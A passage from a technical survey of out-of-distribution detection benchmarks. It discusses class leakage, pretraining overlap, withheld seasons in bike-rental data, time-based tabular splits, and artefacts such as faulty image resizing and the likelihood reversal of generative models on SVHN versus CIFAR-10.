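In pixel space, one result in 30 fell below chance on Fashion-MNIST and 13 in 30 did on CIFAR-10. The averaging argument for leaked classes may explain why close to half the results in the high-leakage rows are below chance. If other classes fill the region the held-out class would have occupied, removing that class hardly changes the detector. The scores are then much the same as if the class had stayed in the fit set. They average about 0.5, with roughly half the classes below that.

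However, leakage is a coarse measure. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage, but one has seven results below chance and the other has one. With only six rows, the evidence supports using leakage to spot badly mixed datasets but not to predict how badly a detector will do.

### Could one flip the score or use a better detector?

Reversing the OOD score turns a below-chance AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but Ascárate and colleagues argue that the right direction depends on the held-out class. On CIFAR-10 pixels, reversing the scores would lift the 13 below-chance results above chance but push most of the other 17 below it. A user does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar object will turn up, so cannot know when to reverse the score.

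A more serious suggestion is to use a better detector. Ascárate and colleagues accept that a stronger method might bring the AUROC for a particular class above 0.5, but object that it could do so by exploiting quirks of that split, without learning anything that carries over to other unfamiliar classes. This is a fair warning against tuning a detector until a benchmark number improves. It is a less convincing argument that better methods cannot help, because their experiments cover only pixels and one kind of label-free compression. Features from a trained classifier can separate classes that are mixed together in pixel space. In Balachandran's document experiments, the four classes that were actually removed before training all scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with the 77-number detector.

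Classifier features do not always help, though. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because the network was trained only to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. Overlap depends on both the classes and the representation, so it should be measured in the features that the detector uses.

### Why an auditor needs both checks

Balachandran applied a version of the neighbourhood measure to the 52 settings with known leaks and controls. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing, and the average leakage it measured was 0.087 in the leaked settings and 0.094 in the clean ones. A class that the network has trained on tends to form its own cluster, so its examples mostly have neighbours with the same label whether or not the detector was also fitted on that class. A score based on the leak test reached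 an AUROC of 0.995.

There is also a simpler reason the neighbourhood measure could not have distinguished a leaked setting from its matched control. It uses the test examples and their labels but not the fit set. Both settings have the same network and the same OOD class, so the measure should give them the same value, however well it measures overlap.

The leak test has the opposite weakness. When a held-out class is thoroughly mixed with the others, a supervised probe also has trouble separating it, so the test's first condition fails and the test doesn't flag a leak. That result is correct, but the AUROC may still be a poor guide to how the detector would handle a more distinct class.

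### Classes that a pretrained network has already learned from

Many image classifiers now start from a backbone, a network pretrained on a large general collection of images, which researchers then adapt to their own classes. A class held out of the adaptation data may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested the effect with backbones pretrained on ImageNet. They retrained only the last layer, on CIFAR-100, and used new pictures from 30 ImageNet classes as OOD data. With softmax confidence as the score, the results depended heavily on how the backbone was pretrained.

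| Backbone | Pretraining | AUROC on ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo v2) | 0.49 |
| ViT-S | With labels | 0.90 |
| ViT-S | Without labels (iBOT) | 0.56 |

On CIFAR-10 images, which were not part of the pretraining data, the two ResNets were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.69. Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. Pretraining with labels pulls each class into a compact group, which tends to stay outside the regions the new classifier assigns to its own classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the pictures of a class more scattered, and some land inside those regions. Prior exposure can therefore make a class easier to detect, as in Balachandran's controls, but does not always.

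The choice of detector also matters. When Miyai and colleagues ignored the new classifier and measured the distance to the nearest ID examples in the backbone's own features, every backbone scored close to 1.00 on the same test. Image quality may explain some of that, since CIFAR images are tiny and had to be enlarged, unlike ImageNet photographs. With Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, as the ID data, the same switch of detector raised MoCo v2's score from 0.85 to 0.96 and made almost no difference for the backbones pretrained with labels.

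The evidence conflicts for larger collections. Li and colleagues compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual thousand classes were drawn. AUROC rose sharply for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining set including the OOD data. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) also found that ImageNet-21K pretraining gave the strongest detectors on the near-OOD set NINCO.

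But *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, found that this pretraining was not substantially more helpful for OOD classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K than for the rest. This is the more direct test because it compares classes within the same benchmark, while the jump on ImageNet-OOD could come from the wider range of features a model learns from a larger collection. It is too early to say that exposure to the particular classes inflates these scores. A paper that reports such a score should still name the pretraining data, because scores from models trained on 21,000 classes and on a thousand are not directly comparable.

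### What counts as in-distribution for a web-scale model?

Models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web, make the problem harder because we can assume few everyday objects are new to them. The usual answer is to stop defining ID data by what the model was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an input as OOD for a CLIP-based detector if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. The detector compares the image with each name and rejects it if none matches well. If the user lists only vehicles, a dog is OOD, even if the training data included many captioned images of dogs.

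*NegRefine* (2025) and *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) both keep this definition. It lets anyone check which images are OOD without access to the pretraining data. But a high score then shows that the system can keep to a list of classes, and is little evidence of how it would handle an object it has never encountered.

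Two benchmarks from 2026 instead define OOD by what is difficult for models. *OODBench* rejects definitions based on unseen categories as ill-posed and impossible to verify for these models. Its OOD examples are familiar categories in unusual forms, or objects with little connection to a picture's main subject, selected with the help of several image–text models. Its hard set consists of the objects that all of these models score as OOD.

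In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a separate boundary between ID and OOD for each model. They pair images with 560 concepts, such as fictional objects and recent developments, and count a concept as recognised if the model's similarity score for the pair exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they record each of 2,000 ordinary reference images' highest similarity to any of the benchmark's concepts, and take the 1,901st smallest value. An image–concept pair that scores at or below the threshold is OOD for that model. Across 37 models, recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, so a pair that is OOD for one model may be ID for another.

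This fits the idea that novelty depends on what a model has learned, but the benchmark measures recognition, not detection. A model can fail to recognise a concept that appeared many times in its training data, and the benchmark does not test whether the model could flag the failure. Using models to select examples also builds in some of the difficulty. Luo and colleagues chose their harder subset for its low similarity scores under one CLIP model, but all 37 models did worse on it, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to that model.

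A third approach is to compare the test images directly with the pretraining data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this for LAION, a public collection of web images, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images in feature space. Their own artificially distorted images had a distance of about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for an older set of corrupted ImageNet images. These distances can be used to rank test sets but not to determine where OOD begins. The comparison is also possible only when the pretraining data are public, and most leading models' data are not.

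## What does a withheld season or period test?

When a model predicts a number, there are no classes to hold out, so researchers can withhold a period of time instead. In Natural Posterior Network, Charpentier and colleagues did this with Bike Sharing, a table of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained models to predict hourly rentals using only summer data, then treated winter, spring and autumn as three separate OOD sets. This tests covariate shift, because the weather differs between a January hour and a July hour but the model's task is the same.

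### Columns that reveal the season

Charpentier and colleagues removed four columns from the inputs (record index, date, season and month) because they would make detection trivial. The season column, for example, has a single value throughout the training data, so any other value identifies an OOD row. It also causes a scaling problem, because they rescale every input to unit variance and a constant column has zero variance. If the software avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny number to the divisor, every row from another season gets an enormous value in that column.

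The record index numbers the rows chronologically, so the two summers occupy two blocks of numbers, and any row outside those blocks must come from another season. In use, an index or timestamp would also put every future row beyond the training range, and a detector might flag that row even if the hour was ordinary.

The remaining inputs are less clear. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) lists 17 columns. Excluding the target and the four removed columns leaves 12: year, hour, holiday, weekday, working day, weather category, temperature, "feels-like" temperature, humidity, wind speed, and counts of casual and registered riders. Charpentier and colleagues report 11 inputs but do not list them. They are unlikely to have used both rider counts, because the two add up to the target and their best models still had a typical error of about 50 rentals an hour. They may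 have dropped one of the counts, which would give 11 inputs, but this is a guess. Temperature was almost certainly an input, because it is not among the columns they say they removed.

### Scores on the three seasons

Charpentier and colleagues built normal and Poisson versions of most of their models. The normal version treats rentals as a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped spread around the prediction, while the Poisson version treats them as a count whose variance equals its mean. For dropout and the ensemble, the OOD score uses the variance of the predicted means. Evidential Regression, another method in the comparison, is a single network that also predicts its own uncertainty. The table gives AUROC out of 100, with AUPR in brackets.

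| Model | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, normal | 54.0 (15.3) | 51.2 (13.7) | 53.9 (15.1) |
| Evidential Regression, normal | 55.3 (17.2) | 53.8 (15.5) | 52.4 (14.8) |
| Ensemble, normal | 81.5 (42.5) | 67.1 (21.3) | 67.8 (22.0) |
| Natural Posterior Network, normal | 87.7 (55.0) | 68.7 (23.3) | 71.7 (27.8) |
| Dropout, Poisson | 55.3 (16.0) | 50.8 (13.5) | 59.1 (18.1) |
| Ensemble, Poisson | 95.3 (83.9) | 75.6 (34.2) | 78.9 (41.3) |
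| Natural Posterior Network, Poisson | 96.7 (85.2) | 78.5 (37.0) | 82.4 (42.7) |

The chance level of AUPR follows from the split, as it does for the motor data. If the seasons are equally long and every row of a withheld season serves as OOD data, summer makes up 0.15/1.15, or 13%, of each test set, which is roughly 650 summer hours against 4,300 from the withheld season. Guessing would then score an AUPR of about 13, and the worst possible ranking would score 6.8. Normal dropout's AUPRs of 14 to 15 are therefore close to chance, as are its AUROCs of 51 to 54. As with the motor data, scores this low rule out a test that used only 15% of the withheld rows, because no ranking could then score below about 31.

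The low share of summer hours also explains why a good AUROC can come with a modest AUPR. If a threshold accepts 80% of the summer hours and 20% of the winter hours, it accepts about 520 summer hours and 870 winter hours, so only 37% of the accepted hours are from summer.

Switching from a normal to a Poisson distribution raises Natural Posterior Network's winter AUROC by nine points and the ensemble's by 14, although the seasons are the same. But the Poisson version's predicted ranges are much less reliable for ordinary summer hours. Charpentier and colleagues compare how often the true value falls inside a predicted range with how often it should. The error is 31.0 for the Poisson version and 2.0 for the normal one, and they suggest that the Poisson distribution is a mismatch for this task.

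The model's settings matter even more. Charpentier and colleagues tried 60 combinations of latent size, certainty budget and flow type. For the normal version, the winter AUPR ranged from 21 to 72, a wider spread than the gap between any two normal models in the table. For the Poisson version, they report the combination with the highest winter AUPR, although at least 11 others predicted rentals more accurately. If they chose it for its OOD scores, the reported figures are too optimistic, just as when a researcher tunes on held-out classes. The 1.4-point lead over the Poisson ensemble would then be weak evidence that the method is better.

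### Is the detector just reading the temperature?

Temperature is the obvious explanation for winter's high scores. Winter hours are mostly much colder than summer hours, while spring and autumn temperatures overlap with summer's. Both Natural Posterior Network and the ensemble score much higher on winter than on spring or autumn. Temperature may also explain autumn's small lead over spring. If the table's seasons run between solstices and equinoxes, spring includes most of June and autumn includes most of December, so autumn should be colder.

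Sources disagree about what the season codes mean, which complicates this reading. The UCI Machine Learning Repository now lists codes 1 to 4 as winter, spring, summer and autumn. Fanaee-T's original documentation file for the data, *Bike Sharing Dataset*, lists them as spring, summer, autumn and winter, as does the dataset library OpenML. In Hugging Face's *bike sharing tabular*, a copy of the table, the rows for 1 January 2011 have code 1, so code 1 is winter, as in UCI's current list.

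We don't know which list Charpentier and colleagues followed. If they used the older one, their "summer" training data really came from spring. The easiest season to detect, labelled "winter", would then be autumn, and the hardest, labelled "spring", would be winter. Temperature could hardly explain that order. The scores fit the temperature explanation better with the current codes, but choosing the codes for that reason and then counting the fit as evidence for the explanation would be circular. Anyone with the original source code could resolve this by checking which months the training rows come from.

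Three experiments would test the temperature explanation directly:

- Use temperature alone as the OOD score and compute its AUROC for each season.
- Remove both temperature columns, retrain the model, and see whether the winter score falls.
- Compare winter and summer hours that have the same temperature. If the detector can no longer tell them apart, temperature accounts for its success.

Charpentier and colleagues report none of these, but rough figures show what the first might find. Suppose summer hours average 26°C with a standard deviation of 4, winter hours 6°C with a standard deviation of 6, and spring hours 18°C with a standard deviation of 7. If all three follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random summer hour is warmer than a random winter hour is

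Φ((26 − 6) / √(4² + 6²)) = Φ(2.77) ≈ 0.997

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For spring the same formula gives 0.84. These temperatures are illustrative and do not come from the table. But if the real ones are similar, a thermometer would beat every detector in the paper on both seasons. The thermometer has the advantage of knowing that cold is the unfamiliar direction, although for winter a rule that flags any temperature far from the summer average, hot or cold, would do about as well.

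An informative input is not enough on its own. Dropout presumably received the same temperature readings as the other models, but its winter AUROC was only 54, probably because its predictions do not vary much more in winter than in summer. Noise is also possible, since dropout estimates a variance from only five runs, but it is a less likely explanation because the ensemble reached 81.5 with only five networks.

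### What the OOD label means for a season

A withheld season is defined by its dates, whereas a held-out motor fault is a different condition from the known ones. A warm, dry afternoon in late May can have the same values in every column as one in July, yet the benchmark labels the May afternoon OOD and the July one ID. No detector can separate such pairs, so the best possible AUROC is below 1.

Suppose a share q of the spring hours is indistinguishable from summer hours and a detector separates the rest perfectly. It can only guess on the first group, so its AUROC is

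q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/2

With this formula, the normal version's AUROC of 0.687 is what a perfect detector would score if 63% of spring hours looked exactly like summer. But the Poisson version scored 0.785, so the share can be at most 43%, assuming both versions received the same inputs. The normal version's lower score is therefore partly due to missing spring hours that were detectable. For winter, the Poisson version's 0.967 limits the share to about 7%.

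The season label also does not show whether the model's prediction is wrong. Under pure covariate shift, the relation between inputs and rentals stays the same, and a model that has learned it well may extrapolate correctly. For example, few people rent bicycles at four in the morning in any season, so a prediction for that hour in January may be accurate even though the training data contain no hours that cold. But if people's habits change between spring and summer, two hours with identical inputs can have different numbers of rentals, and a detector that uses only the inputs cannot distinguish them. Charpentier and colleagues report prediction errors for the summer test rows but not for the other seasons, so their results do not show whether the flagged hours were the ones the model got wrong.

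Error can even fall under a shift, as it did in *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023), a benchmark of three large tables for testing predictions on shifted data. Two of the tables, one real and one synthetic, contain minute-by-minute sensor readings from cargo ships over four years, and the task is to predict a ship's power use. Kolesnikov split these two tables by time and wind speed and trained a standard network.

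| Mean error in kilowatts | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ship data, validation set | 872 | 705 |
| Synthetic ship data, test set | 875 | 932 |
| Real ship data, validation set | 1,002 | 628 |
| Real ship data, test set | 996 | 1,576 |

On the validation sets, the network made smaller errors in the shifted conditions than in the familiar ones. All nine alternative training methods that Kolesnikov tested showed the same reversal. This may be because the ships used less power in those conditions, which would make errors in kilowatts smaller. On the test sets, the shift raised the error by 6.6% for the synthetic data and 58% for the real data. A detector that flagged every shifted row would get a perfect AUROC on both the validation and test sets, but on the validation sets it would reject the rows with the smaller average error.

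### Seasons return, but years do not

A withheld season tests whether a detector flags inputs from a part of the year missing from its training data. If the missing season is winter, the operator could fix the gap by collecting data for a full year, which would make winter in-distribution. But if a city keeps adding cycle lanes or a rental company keeps gaining members, no amount of past data covers next year. A detector may then have to register the change without rejecting every new row for being later than the training data.

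Bike Sharing covers two years, so researchers could use it to study both kinds of change. Training on all of 2011 and testing on 2012 would keep the seasons the same and change only the year. Fanaee-T also suggests a third use, finding one-off events such as Hurricane Sandy, which reached Washington at the end of October 2012. In the season split, the hours affected by the storm are a tiny part of the autumn data, and a detector could miss them all with almost no effect on its score.

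A table that covers a single year cannot separate the effect of the season from the effect of time passing. One example is the third table in Wild-Tab, which comes from Shifts, a collection that Malinin and colleagues published in 2021. It has more than four million rows from September 2018 to September 2019, and the task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground from 123 weather variables. A later date in this table is always a different time of year, and the split also changes the climate, from tropical to polar. The average error rose 29%, from 1.35°C in familiar conditions to 1.74°C in shifted ones, but this rise cannot be attributed to the passage of time alone.

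### Should a detector flag a later date?

Some benchmarks that split data by time treat the later rows as OOD inputs that a detector should flag. Others measure whether the model still predicts well on those rows and don't test detection.

A 2019 benchmark by Ren and colleagues treats classes of bacteria discovered before a cut-off date as ID and classes discovered later as OOD. It tests whether a detector can recognise a semantic shift. The later bacteria existed before anyone described them, and they may be at least as biologically similar to the known classes as those classes are to each other. The split imitates the order in which a real system would meet new classes, but it does not control how hard those classes are to detect.

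Kolesnikov describes Wild-Time, which includes hospital records and satellite images, as a benchmark of shifts over time. Wild-Time and Wild-Tab are both benchmarks for OOD generalisation. On Wild-Tab, none of the nine methods designed to improve OOD generalisation beat standard training by a significant margin.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, built the NEO-Tab benchmark from 14 tables. The test rows come from new groups, such as people absent from the training data, or from later periods, and one class in each table is left out of training. The detector has to accept rows from the known classes, even when they come from new groups or later periods, and flag only rows from the unknown class.

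| Split | What changes in the test data | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | Season | Flag the other seasons |
| Bacteria | Classes discovered later | Flag the new classes |
| Shifts weather, as used in Wild-Tab | Date and climate | Predict accurately |
| Ship power in Wild-Tab | Date and wind speed | Predict accurately |
| Wild-Time | Date of records or images | Predict accurately |
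| NEO-Tab | Group or period, plus one unknown class | Accept new groups and periods, flag the unknown class |

Bike Sharing and NEO-Tab give opposite labels to similar changes. A detector that is very sensitive to unusual conditions would do well on the first and raise false alarms on the second. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but a benchmark score is useful only if the labels match what the user wants flagged. A rental company that would rather get no forecast than one based on the wrong season should want winter flagged, while a bank that screens payments cannot reject every transaction from a new month.

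NEO-Tab also shows how much a random split can inflate a score. Wu and colleagues tested detectors built on tabular foundation models, which read a labelled table and classify new rows without further training. They ran each test twice with the same OOD rows, once with ID rows from groups or periods the model had already seen and once with ID rows from new ones. On six tables, using new groups or periods lowered the AUROC of all eight detectors by 5.2 to 15.8 points and changed their ranking.

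A random split may also have inflated the Bike Sharing scores, as shared recordings may have inflated those for the motor data. If Charpentier and colleagues assigned summer hours to the training and test sets at random, a test hour at 3 p.m. will often have 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. from the same day in the training set, with nearly the same weather. Winter hours have no such neighbours in the training set.

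Wu and colleagues use held-out groups to improve detection as well as measure it. Their method removes each group or block of time in turn from the training table and scores its rows using the rest. This shows how unfamiliar a new but acceptable period normally looks, so the detector can flag only rows that look stranger than that. Across the 14 tables, its average AUROC was 81.8, compared with 74.2 for a standard nearest-neighbour distance and 56.6 for softmax confidence. On random splits, the same three detectors scored 86.5, 78.6 and 67.6.

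These averages are weaker evidence about time than they appear, because only two of the 14 tables are split by time and the rest are split by group. The theory behind the method also assumes that new groups come from the same population as the old ones. This is reasonable for a new person in a study, and perhaps for another ordinary summer, but a steady trend violates it because next year will differ from every past block in the same direction.

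Researchers could apply NEO-Tab's approach to Bike Sharing by training on summer 2011, using summer 2012 as the ID test data and the other seasons of 2012 as OOD data. A detector would then have to accept summer data from a new year while flagging data from the other seasons.

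## Why can one image dataset be too easy to tell from another?

Researchers who work with images rarely need to hold anything out. After training a classifier on one dataset, they can download a second, resize its images to match, and label them all OOD, without retraining. But the two datasets differ in many ways besides what their images show, and a detector can score highly by detecting any of those differences.

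### The usual pairs

The Charpentier papers use some of the most familiar pairs. For models trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the OOD data are KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and Fashion-MNIST. Images in all three sets are grey and 28 by 28 pixels, so they need no resizing. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the OOD data are SVHN, which contains house numbers, or CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits. SVHN images are already 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10's, but the CelebA portraits are larger and must be scaled down.

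Papers once chose their own pairs of datasets, which made their scores hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set a standard list that many later papers use.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes or 200 of them | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

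Tiny ImageNet contains reduced-size images from 200 ImageNet classes, Textures contains close-ups of patterned surfaces, Places365 contains scenes, and OpenImage-O contains photos selected from a large general collection.

The meaning of "near" varies between rows. For the two CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD data by content, so the near sets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, patterns or scenery. They found ImageNet's thousand classes too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD data by how well existing detectors performed on it. The finding that near-OOD data are harder for ImageNet models therefore partly reflects how they grouped the data.

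Each near group also includes one set from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, and SSB-hard comes from the larger ImageNet-21K. Using a shared source keeps differences in cameras and processing small, as holding out a class does, but without shrinking the training set.

### Differences that have nothing to do with content

To feed an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 network, a researcher enlarges it from 28 to 32 pixels and copies its grey channel into the red, green and blue channels. Every pixel then has three equal values, which is rare in a colour photograph. A rule that checks only for equal values would separate the two datasets almost perfectly, without using any information about shape.

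Other differences are less obvious. A large photograph shrunk to 32 pixels has crisp edges, while a tiny picture enlarged for an ImageNet network is blurred. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of eight-pixel blocks, and resizing changes the grid's spacing. Framing also differs. Every CelebA picture has a face in the middle, while a close-up of fabric fills the frame.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) separated these effects from content using DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles. If the ID data are photographs of half the classes, photographs of the other half differ only in content, sketches of the first half only in style, and sketches of the other half in both. Across four detectors, a change of content alone was generally the hardest to detect, a change of style alone was easier, and a change of both, as in most cross-dataset pairs, was the easiest.

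### A resizing error in two popular test sets

For several years, many papers tested CIFAR-10 detectors on resized versions of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scene images. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that an incorrect resizing procedure had added artificial noise to both sets.

Noise of this kind usually appears when software shrinks a picture without averaging. Shrinking an image from 256 pixels per side to 32 leaves one pixel for every 64, and a good method averages all 64. A poor one interpolates between only the few pixels nearest to each sampling point. The pixels across a finely striped shirt, for instance, might alternate between 0 and 1. Averaging turns them into an even 0.5, while picking single pixels can produce an irregular sequence such as 0, 1, 1, 0.

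Tack and colleagues measured the noise with total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

The shirt's four pixels have a total variation of 0 after blending and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 after careless sampling. The OOD score was the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the training images. This detector has no network and uses no information about objects. The table compares its AUROC, out of 100, with that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax confidence.

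| OOD data | Total variation | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| LSUN, repaired | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet, repaired | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

A one-line calculation outperformed a trained classifier on the faulty sets but fell to about chance or below on the repaired ones, where the classifier lost only one to three points. Detectors trained without class labels had gained more from the fault. One such detector, which learns to recognise whether a picture has been rotated, fell from 89.2 to 77.7 on LSUN, and Tack and colleagues' own method fell from 97.5 to 90.3.

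These falls don't measure the effect of the resizing error alone, because the repaired sets also contain different pictures. For the repaired ImageNet set, Tack and colleagues took 10,000 new images from 26 classes, after leaving out four that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as "airliner", and some of the change may come from that selection. The total-variation score's fall from 95.7 to 44.1 is better evidence of the error's effect, since it is hard to see how a new choice of objects could cause it.

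Zhang and colleagues exclude the faulty sets from OpenOOD. They reviewed the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found that several papers still used faulty sets of this kind.

Total variation alone scores 85.9 on SVHN, less than three points behind the classifier, even though SVHN has no resizing fault. House numbers tend to consist of a few flat areas of colour, so they are smoother than most photographs of animals and vehicles. A detector can therefore score respectably on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without recognising digits.

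### Why generative models prefer house numbers

The same smoothness causes the opposite failure in detectors based on generative models. These models learn to produce new pictures like those in their training set, and several kinds can also compute a probability density for any given picture, called its likelihood. A detector can then flag pictures with low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a large normalizing flow. They found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than pictures from CIFAR-10.

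They report likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model would need to encode each of an image's 3,072 values. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.46 |
| SVHN, test | 2.39 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.59 |

The gap of 1.07 bits between the two test sets comes to about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house-number image has a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, as did a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST. Averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

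Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by variance. Suppose the training data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned that distribution perfectly. The average log density of data with mean 0 and standard deviation s under this model is

−0.92 − s²/2

which is −1.42 for the training data and −1.04 for OOD data with s = 0.5. The narrower data score higher because they stay near the peak, although the model has made no mistake. Over thousands of pixel values such small advantages add up.

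SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average images, but SVHN's pixel variance, summed over all positions, is lower in each of the three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). For a simplified Glow that stretches every input by the same factor, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation in which this lower variance gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, whatever the model's parameters are. Moving pixels towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets, as this explanation predicts.

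Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) propose image complexity as the cause in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, for example with PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9, so ranking the images from smallest to largest file would give nearly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest likelihood.

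They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. However, averaging also pulls the values towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, so this experiment cannot show whether simplicity or low variance raised the likelihood. The two explanations may be largely the same, since low-contrast images usually compress well.

Serrà and colleagues correct for image complexity by taking the number of bits the model needs to encode an image and subtracting the number a general-purpose compressor needs. A high result means that the compressor does well relative to the model, which suggests that the image is unlike the training data. These are their AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

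| OOD data | Likelihood alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) describes the reversal as virtually disappearing after this correction. That is true of the simple datasets, but the last two rows need a more cautious reading. Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the ID data, so the model had already seen them, and even new CIFAR-10 images score 0.618 where a fair test would give 0.5. CIFAR-100's 0.736 therefore overstates how well the corrected score separates the two datasets. With another generative model, PixelCNN++, the corrected score on CIFAR-100 was 0.535.

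Posterior Network and its successor compute densities from learned features instead of pixels, so the densities no longer depend directly on contrast. However, OOD inputs can still receive higher densities than the training data if their features gather near the centre of the training features.

### The case for dropping the easy pairs, and for keeping them

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, call it misguided to test detectors on pairs of unrelated datasets. They argue that a system in use should tolerate a new camera or a different level of compression and flag only a change in what the picture shows. On the usual pairs, a detector gets credit for reacting to either kind of change. They recommend holding out a class instead. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) points out that Ahmed and Courville tried only two detectors on three datasets, too few to show how much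 a detector's ranking can vary from one dataset to another.

Later evidence supports their concern. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a hand-checked dataset of the same name, designed to avoid unnecessary covariate shift. The paper found that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that the improvements of many newer detectors disappeared on the dataset's cleaner images.

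Shafaei, Schmidt and Little raised a different objection in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (2018). A detector tuned on one OOD dataset may only learn to recognise that dataset, so they test it on another. OpenOOD follows this advice in part by tuning and testing on separate classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, however, it tunes on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and uses the other classes as a near-OOD test set, so any quirks from shrinking the Tiny ImageNet pictures are present in both.

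The far sets are still worth keeping because failing them is informative. Researchers found the likelihood reversal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one of the easiest pairs. In OpenOOD's results, a detector called RankFeat had an average AUROC of 38 on the far sets for the 200-class version of ImageNet. That is well below guessing, and it is enough to reject that combination of detector and network. Passing a far set is a minimum requirement and shouldn't be treated as evidence that a detector will do well on harder cases.

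Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that some benchmarks are trivial but others contain OOD inputs that are practically undetectable, so making a test harder does not always make it better.

### Which sets are close to solved?

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a score for every set on OpenOOD's list. It compares 13 existing detectors, whose results come from OpenOOD, with six new variants that measure how sharply a function of the classifier's output curves around an input's features. All 19 work on an already trained network. For each set, the tables give the AUROC of softmax confidence and of the best detector.

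| OOD data | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set (near) | 87.2 | 89.7 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 88.9 | 91.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| MNIST (far) | 92.6 | 95.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 |
| SVHN (far) | 91.5 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 87.4 |
| Textures (far) | 89.9 | 95.2 | 77.3 | 85.9 |
| Places365 (far) | 88.9 | 93.5 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

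| OOD data | ImageNet-200, softmax | ImageNet-200, best | ImageNet-1K, softmax | ImageNet-1K, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| NINCO (near) | 86.3 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 92.8 | 95.1 | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| Textures (far) | 88.4 | 95.8 | 82.4 | 98.0 |
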